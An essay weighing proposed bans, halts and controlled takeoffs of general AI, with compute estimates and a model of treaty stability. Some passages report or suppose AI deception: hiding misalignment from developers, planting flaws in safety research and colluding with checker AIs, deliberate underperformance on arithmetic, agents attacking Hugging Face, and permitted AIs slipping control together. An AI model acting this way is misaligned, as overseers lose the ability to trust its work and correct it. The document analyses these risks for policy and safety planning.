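The figure for ProtBERT comes from *ProtModernBERT* (2026). Under the MIRI draft, a university could train any of the first four without asking permission. Only ESM3 is above the limit, and it's an outlier. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, and those with published estimates took between 10¹⁷ and 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Epoch thinks a lack of good data holds the field back more than a lack of compute. If so, a compute limit would do little harm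 to biology, and the money companies saved on large training runs would help the field most if they spent it on experiments.

### How much specialised AI owes to general AI

Some of these successes depended on general AI. AlphaFold 2 borrowed its attention method from the transformer. In late 2025, Waymo said that part of its driving system came from Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and helped the system understand rare events, such as a vehicle on fire ahead. If better general models were banned, Waymo would still have its current Gemini model. But if the ban also stopped research into better general methods, biologists and car makers would have fewer new ideas to borrow.

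Many professional tools are general models with extra training. *Thomson* (2026) describes two from a project by Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax research, and Imperial College London. A model can lose old skills as it learns new ones, so the team blended the retrained parameters with the originals to keep both, according to Imperial College London's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach*. Training took about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP for the larger model and about 1.6 × 10²³ for the smaller one. Both exceed the 10²³ limit on post-training in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, so a ban like this would also stop some AI that people would call specialised.

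Mathematics is a harder case for specialised AI, because general models have overtaken specialised ones there. In 2024, two specialised DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and took up to three days on one of them. A year later, general models from DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six within the students' time limit. The hundreds of results that OpenAI published in October 2026 also came from a general model.

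A mathematician needs a model to be intelligent and perhaps general, but doesn't need it to act on its own. Under Aguirre's scheme, a company could register and then train a model that only wrote proofs, because it would be strong in intelligence and generality but not autonomy. The MIRI draft offers no such route for a large general model, because its limit depends on compute, regardless of whether the model acts on its own.

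General models are also cheaper when people have many small needs, mainly because somebody has to collect the data for each specialised model and build it. If that takes five engineers a year at $200,000 each, a thousand specialised models would cost $1 billion in salaries. The computing would cost far less. At the rental price used earlier, about $560,000 for 10²⁴ FLOP, training a thousand models with 10²² FLOP each would cost $5.6 million, about half as much as training one model the size of GPT-4. Some needs are also too small for anyone to build a special model, such as a shopkeeper wanting help with one odd letter from the tax office.

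Most of the drafted bans would let a shopkeeper keep her existing chatbot. Developers can also spread the cost of a base model by adapting it into several specialised ones. Epoch found that 253 of the 1,196 biology models it examined were adapted from earlier models, most often from the ESM-2 family of protein models. This works well within one field, but a model trained on proteins is no use for accounting.

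### Why tools become agents

The most serious objection to relying on AI tools is that people will turn them into agents. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that a company that uses agents will beat one that uses tools, because an agent can act without waiting for a person. Agents may also learn faster, because they can choose which experiments to try.

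This change takes very little code. A short program prompts the model for the next step, carries it out, sends back the result and repeats. Programmers did this with GPT-4 within weeks of its release in March 2023. The results were mostly poor, because the model got stuck or kept repeating the same steps, but newer models can keep working for hours.

An agent that can act without approval at each step saves a lot of time. It would finish a task of 60 ten-second steps in ten minutes. If someone had to approve every step and took a minute each time, the task would take 70 minutes, including an hour of that person's attention. Most people would soon stop checking, or approve everything without reading it.

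Aguirre partly anticipates this by counting a system as autonomous if people can "easily" make it act on its own, so a company couldn't avoid his rules by selling the model without the short program. But this makes his classification more restrictive than it first appears. If a general model plans as well as an expert, someone can ask it for a plan one step at a time and carry out each step automatically. Nearly every highly capable general model would then count as autonomous, leaving few in the category of intelligent, general systems that only answer questions. The mathematician's model would stay in that category only if it were good at proofs and bad at most other things, or if its owner could reliably prevent people from running it in a loop.

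An owner that keeps a model on its own servers could try to control how customers use it, by limiting how many requests each customer sends or requiring a person's approval before the model spends money or deletes files. These controls wouldn't work once the model's parameters were public, so Aguirre wants strong restrictions on publishing powerful models.

Bengio accepts that people could build an agent around his predictor. He replies that such an agent would have no goals of its own and that the predictor's warnings about harm would be honest. This would help a user who wanted to avoid harm, but a criminal could remove the guardrail and use the same predictions to choose the most effective attack.

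A rule against AI agents would have to withstand strong demand for them, from safety researchers as well as customers. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reports that OpenAI and Google are investing heavily in agents. Bengio argues in the same article that we don't need agents to get the rewards of AI, but *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from his organisation LawZero, lists extending the predictor into an agent among its current research directions.

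### When a specialised system is dangerous

A system can also be dangerous without being general or autonomous. In 2022 researchers at a small American drug company reported that they had changed a program that normally avoided poisonous molecules so that it favoured them. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of the molecules, and making one would have taken a chemist and a laboratory.

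Compute limits don't help much with specialised biology models. The American government's 2023 executive order on AI, since withdrawn, set a special reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but training RoseTTAFold used less than 0.5% of that. Epoch found documented safeguards in only 1.4% of biology models other than large language models, and about 23% of all the models in its database have public parameters. A developer can leave data on dangerous viruses out of training, but someone with the parameters may be able to add it back through further training.

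One reply is that these systems need different controls. A program that designs viruses can't order the materials or decide to attack anyone, so governments can restrict who uses it and require companies that make DNA to screen orders. Aguirre adds that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive. This is a reasonable answer, but a ban on general AI could make the problem worse if companies moved money and researchers into specialised biology before those controls existed.

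A specialised system for AI research would threaten the ban. Suppose a program did nothing but find cheaper ways to train neural networks. It would be strong only in intelligence, so under Aguirre's table a company could train it without telling anyone. Aguirre does say it would be wise to forbid systems that can improve themselves without human help. But this program would improve other models, and people would choose which of its suggestions to use, so the prohibition would need broader wording to cover it.

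### Which benefits would survive

Specialised AI works best when people can define a right answer in advance and give it many examples to learn from. Forecasters have decades of weather records, and AlphaFold 2 learned from roughly 170,000 protein shapes that laboratories had worked out. Specialised AI would therefore probably keep improving weather forecasts, protein predictions and readings of medical scans even under a ban as strict as MIRI's. It would probably make self-driving cars safer too, though progress might be slower without new general models to build on.

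The ban would do more damage to work that nobody can specify in advance. In 1987 Japanese biologists noticed a repeating pattern in the DNA of a bacterium and didn't know what it was for. Twenty years later, other researchers showed that bacteria use these patterns to defend themselves against viruses, and in 2012 a third group turned the defence into the gene-editing tool CRISPR. No one in 1987 could have specified gene editing as a task for a specialised AI. If Amodei is right that much of biology depends on a few discoveries like this one, specialised AI would speed up the steps between them and leave most of the discoveries to people.

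Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* concedes that cures would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost". Aguirre thinks the delay is worth accepting, because we can build AGI later if it becomes safe, and almost everyone would still benefit. At the present death rate, however, more than 600 million people would die during a ten-year delay.

How much of this kind of research a ban would prevent depends on the draft. Under MIRI's draft, a biologist who found a strange pattern in DNA could ask an existing general model what the pattern might be for, but could never ask a better one. Under Aguirre's, companies could keep training better models up to 10²⁷ FLOP if they persuaded a government that the models were safe.

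## Would an early halt give up the AI needed for safety research?

A safety researcher under the MIRI draft would be in the same position as that biologist. She could use existing models, but not more capable ones. She works on alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably do what people want, which someone has to solve before anyone can safely build superintelligence. If people can't solve it without more capable AI, the world might be no better prepared when an early halt ended.

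Under a global halt, governments would stop the development of more capable general AI until they had good reason to think people could control it. In a controlled takeoff, they would let development continue slowly under international supervision, and developers would use each generation of AI to make the next one safer.

### What safety researchers could still do

A halt like MIRI's would leave researchers the models they already have, and the draft lists safety evaluations among the work that could get an exception. Its compute limits would rarely get in their way. Suppose researchers want to train an existing model to admit its mistakes, and the model uses 100 billion parameters per token. Before they needed approval, they could train it on

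10²² / (6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁰ tokens

That is about 17 billion tokens, which is plenty for most experiments of this kind.

The draft's restrictions on research could cause more trouble. A method for understanding how a model reasons may also help researchers improve its reasoning, so inspectors would have to decide whether it was safety research or banned work on capabilities. Supporters of a controlled takeoff complain that MIRI's treaty would slow practical safety work when it should speed that work up.

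The larger loss would be the chance to study systems closer to superintelligence, because some problems may appear only in more capable models. For example, a model can't hide a plan from its developers very well until it can guess how they will check for it.

The loss also depends on when the halt starts. A halt at the end of 2026 would leave safety researchers with agents that can run experiments for days, whereas one in early 2025 would have left them with models that needed constant help.

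### What AI has contributed to safety research

Anthropic's agents have already outperformed people on the safety problem of using a weak model to supervise a stronger one. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated alignment researchers had mitigated ten target failures, and it compared the automated researchers with 28 human researchers.

In both studies, people chose the problem beforehand. In the first, they also wrote the scoring rules, so the agents could try something, check the score and try again. Nobody has a score like that for whether a superintelligence is aligned. An aligned AI and one waiting for a chance to act against us might give the same answer to every test question.

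Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the nonprofit AI Futures Project. He was asked why companies couldn't just fix problems as they came up, as OpenAI could after its agents attacked Hugging Face. He replied that a very capable AI might realise it was misaligned and conceal this until it no longer needed to. He calls such cases hidden failures. OpenAI could learn from the Hugging Face attack because the attack was visible.

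So the experiments are good evidence that AI can speed up safety research when people can say what they want and measure whether they got it. They are much weaker evidence that AI can find a failure nobody is looking for, or that a fix for today's models would still work on a superintelligence. The agents' solution to the supervision problem didn't transfer cleanly even to full-sized versions of existing models, a far smaller step than the one to superintelligence.

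### The case for a controlled takeoff

The most detailed plan for a controlled takeoff is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It describes a future in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Kokotajlo doubts that people could solve alignment by themselves in ten years. But he finds it plausible that they could do it in a few years with the help of a billion AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person. This assumes that those AIs are aligned and aren't deceiving anyone.

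He doesn't think the work could be done in a few months, even with such help. Developers would probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and might have to restart some training runs with a different design. Safety measures would also take computing power and time.

A halt also might not last. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the team behind the plan chose not to recommend a full shutdown because they think the agreement would be unstable, so governments have to keep moving forward and give people some of the benefits. An election or a change of leader could end a treaty that had taken years to negotiate. If that happened before anyone had solved alignment, the race would start again with much the same dangers.

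### Could people trust the AI they relied on?

Supporters of a halt reply that an AI able to do the hardest parts of alignment research would already be too dangerous to trust. To use its work safely, we would first have to solve much of the problem we wanted it to solve.

Suppose AIs doing safety research produce 1,000 results, one of which contains a deliberate flaw, and people have time to check 50 of them thoroughly. They have a 5% chance of checking the flawed one, and might miss the flaw even then. Other AIs could check the remaining 950, but this only helps if they aren't working with the AI that planted the flaw.

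Whether a controlled takeoff can avoid this depends on how capable AI is when it starts trying to deceive its developers about important things, and how capable it must be to get away with it. If AI tries long before it can succeed, researchers will catch clumsy attempts and can test ways to prevent them. People will have very capable, honest helpers if AI could succeed long before it tries. The dangerous case is when AI reaches both levels at about the same time, because researchers then have neither early attempts to study nor honest helpers that are very capable.

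Some evidence suggests that AI models start attempting deception early. Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately got arithmetic questions wrong in 2024, when it was far from able to threaten anyone. This is mildly encouraging for a controlled takeoff, but people only know about the deception they caught. The evidence would look similar if some models were already better at deceiving them.

Supporters of a halt add that lessons from weak systems have to carry over to strong ones, and that the first real test comes when a mistake could be fatal. This is true however slowly AI improves. That alone doesn't make the lessons likely to fail, since engineers often rely on results from smaller or safer versions of a machine. But those engineers usually have a theory of what changes as the machine gets bigger, which AI researchers mostly lack.

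### How long would the agreement have to last?

According to Mowshowitz, Raymond Arnold, who writes about AI safety strategy, has asked how long such a deal would hold, because this matters for the choice between the plans. A reply under the post gives the AI Futures team's estimate of around a 50% chance that its deal would dissolve or become much weaker before 2040. Spread evenly over the eleven years from 2029, that is about 6% a year.

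A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose the world is safe only if the agreement lasts until somebody solves alignment. Let h be the chance each year that the agreement collapses, and let y be the number of years that AI help would save. A controlled takeoff is then the better plan if

q < 1 − (1 − h)^y

where q is the chance that the more capable AI causes a catastrophe before the work is finished. The table gives the highest q at which a controlled takeoff is still better.

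| Yearly chance of collapse | AI saves 5 years | AI saves 20 years | AI saves 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 3% | 14% | 46% | 78% |
| 6% | 27% | 71% | 95% |

Suppose the safety research would take people 30 years without better AI and 10 years with it. If the agreement had a 6% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 16% chance of lasting 30 years and a 54% chance of lasting 10. A controlled takeoff would be worth even a large added risk in that case. If the yearly chance of collapse were 1%, a controlled takeoff would be worth it only if the added risk were below 18%.

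The model treats both agreements as equally stable, which they may not be. A treaty can also become harder to leave as it gets older. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted for more than fifty years, and only one country has announced its withdrawal. A collapse wouldn't make catastrophe certain either, since companies might still get alignment right in a race. So the table overstates how much a short-lived treaty favours a controlled takeoff. Still, someone who expects an agreement to last only a decade or so, rather than a century, has a good reason to want faster progress on safety.

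Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%. He compares it to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but thinks every alternative is worse. In the table, a 15% risk is low enough to favour a controlled takeoff unless the agreement is very stable or AI saves little time.

### The chips that accumulate during a halt

Another objection to halting early is that companies would keep buying chips while they waited. If the agreement then broke down, developers could train and run far more AI researchers than when it began. Kokotajlo thinks they might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, so progress towards superintelligence would be more abrupt.

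Nobody knows how strongly the pace of AI research depends on computing power. Suppose the step from AI that matches human researchers to superintelligence would take a year with the chips available when the agreement starts:

| Computing power | If pace rises in proportion | If pace rises with the square root |
|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | 12 months | 12 months |
| 10 times as much | 5 weeks | 4 months |
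| 100 times as much | 4 days | 5 weeks |

People who had planned to correct mistakes along the way would have very little time to do it in four days.

But the objection doesn't show that a halt is worse than no halt. If a ten-year halt shortened the last step from a year to five weeks, researchers would lose about eleven months with nearly superintelligent systems and gain ten years with weaker ones. That would be a net loss only if a month of research on the stronger systems is worth more than about eleven months on the weaker ones. This could be true, because some problems may only show up near the end, but it is less likely if researchers use the ten years well.

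A halt also need not allow chips to accumulate. The MIRI draft could cap chip production, allowing only modest growth. A law that froze training without limiting chip production would be much more exposed to this problem.

More chips would accumulate under Plan A than under MIRI's halt, because Plan A would let the AI economy grow enormously. Plan A proposes that governments agree to destroy the data centres built since the deal if it breaks down, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction. This is meant to return everyone to roughly the computing power they had when the deal began.

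The threat might be hard to carry out. By the mid-2030s in the scenario, AI does most of the work, so a government that destroyed its new data centres would also destroy much of its economy. That might deter anyone from breaking the deal, or governments might decide at the last moment to keep the chips. Destroying chips also wouldn't erase better training methods. The plan tries to slow their development, but it also requires companies to publish their research, so every country would know the best methods if the race began again.

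### Which plan is easier to enforce?

An early halt and a controlled takeoff both need governments to find the world's AI chips and monitor how people use them. Getting the United States and China to agree to this would be a huge political achievement. Supporters of a halt argue that once the two countries had agreed, also stopping frontier training might not be much harder. Many of the same obstacles stand in the way of a controlled takeoff, so it isn't enough to object that a halt is politically impossible.

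Kokotajlo is optimistic about the inspections. He says about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. The AI Futures team expects a secret project to have about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading laboratories had before the deal. It estimates a 10% chance that such a project would build AI at the level of top human experts before 2040 without being detected.

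After that first step, a halt is simpler than a controlled takeoff. Under MIRI's rules, an inspector mostly has to check whether a group of chips is running a forbidden training run. Under a controlled takeoff, officials also have to judge whether the next model is safe enough to build. They might approve a bad safety case because they misunderstood it or because a company had a lot of influence over them. *AI 2040* considers the possibility that governments approve flawed safety cases.

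Commercial pressure could affect the researchers too. If a competitor is about to release a better model, a safety team has a strong reason to decide that its model is ready. A complete halt removes this pressure, but a controlled takeoff reduces it only if someone with no stake in the result decides when development can continue.

Kokotajlo's comparison suggests how much work this would take. He imagines that, beyond signing a treaty, the American and Chinese governments would keep hundreds of officials in constant contact, much as the American and Soviet governments did when they fought Germany together. They would have to keep cooperating for years, even if relations between the two countries got worse.

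But a halt becomes more complicated the longer it lasts. As methods improve, inspectors have to lower the compute limit and watch smaller groups of chips. They also have to police research, which *AI 2040* would handle by making companies publish it. Kokotajlo told Axios for *First look* that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" (the model's parameters) so that outsiders could check their work. MIRI's plan is simpler in its first year but may not stay simpler over twenty years.

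Governments could also start with a halt and move to a controlled takeoff later. Plan A begins with a pause on new models while people keep using the old ones, according to ITmedia's *“Avoiding AI-caused ruin requires a US-China agreement”*. Plan A would also let governments extend a later pause indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. MIRI's draft would let governments relax its limits. The plans differ most on whether AI near human level should exist before people have worked out how to control it.

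### What the 2026 proposals would let developers build

After the first pause, *AI 2040* would let developers keep improving their models until they outperformed the top human experts, and then hold them at that level until 2040. MIRI would forbid AI this capable, and the Sanders and Casar bill would classify it as superintelligence. Such AI could also do a human scientist's whole job, and William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect most of the benefits of AI to begin once it can do that. Plan A would stop development just after that point, whereas MIRI's draft would stop it well before.

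The scenario's slowdown therefore wouldn't feel slow. The economy would roughly double every year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans would have jobs. Governments would tax the use of AI and robots and pay citizens a dividend, which ITmedia reports would reach about $1 million a year per American in 2035. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. These forecasts are very optimistic about how fast factories and laboratories can grow, but the plan could still be good if growth were much slower.

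Some critics doubt that AI could stay at this level for long. One commenter under Mowshowitz's post argues that millions of AIs as good as top human experts would lead to superintelligence long before 2040. A member of the AI Futures team replied that authorities would closely regulate all legal AI research and that an illegal project would be short of chips. The commenter answered that people would lose control of a million AIs as brilliant as the mathematician John von Neumann, regardless of regulation. The team member's points address the risk of someone secretly building a superintelligence, but they do less to show that people could control the permitted AIs if those AIs worked together.

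Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from September 2026, is much less specific about what developers could build. The outside evaluators and cooperation he asks for could slow development a lot or hardly at all, depending on the pace companies and governments agreed to.

Kokotajlo also suggests smaller steps the United States could take before any treaty. One is to require AI companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and no more than 20% for research and development. Suppose a company now uses 60% of its computing power for research. The rule would cut that to a third of its current level, so a training run that took three months would take nine, and would double the computing power available to customers. The rule would slow the development of precursors and probably make existing AI cheaper to use, although the company would later earn less from better models.

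| Proposal | What developers could build |
|---|---|
| MIRI draft | General models up to 10²⁴ FLOP, and larger specialised ones with an exception |
| Sanders and Casar bill | New models below 10²⁵ FLOP until a federal department is ready |
| *AI 2040* | Models up to the level of top human experts, and superintelligence from 2040 if it is safe |
| 80% of computing for customers | Any model, but more slowly |
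| Amodei's essay | Any model that fits the agreed pace |

The AI Futures authors put the chance of Plan A or something similar at 5% to 20%, and the time left to agree on it may be shorter than the scenario assumes. In *AI 2040*, the deal comes in 2029, a year before AI research would otherwise be fully automated. By July 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate for full automation was already the end of 2028. In November, the AI Futures Project published an update titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. If that is right, a deal in 2029 would be too late for either plan. Governments would have to start with whatever AI exists in 2027, and safety researchers would have had little time to learn from it.
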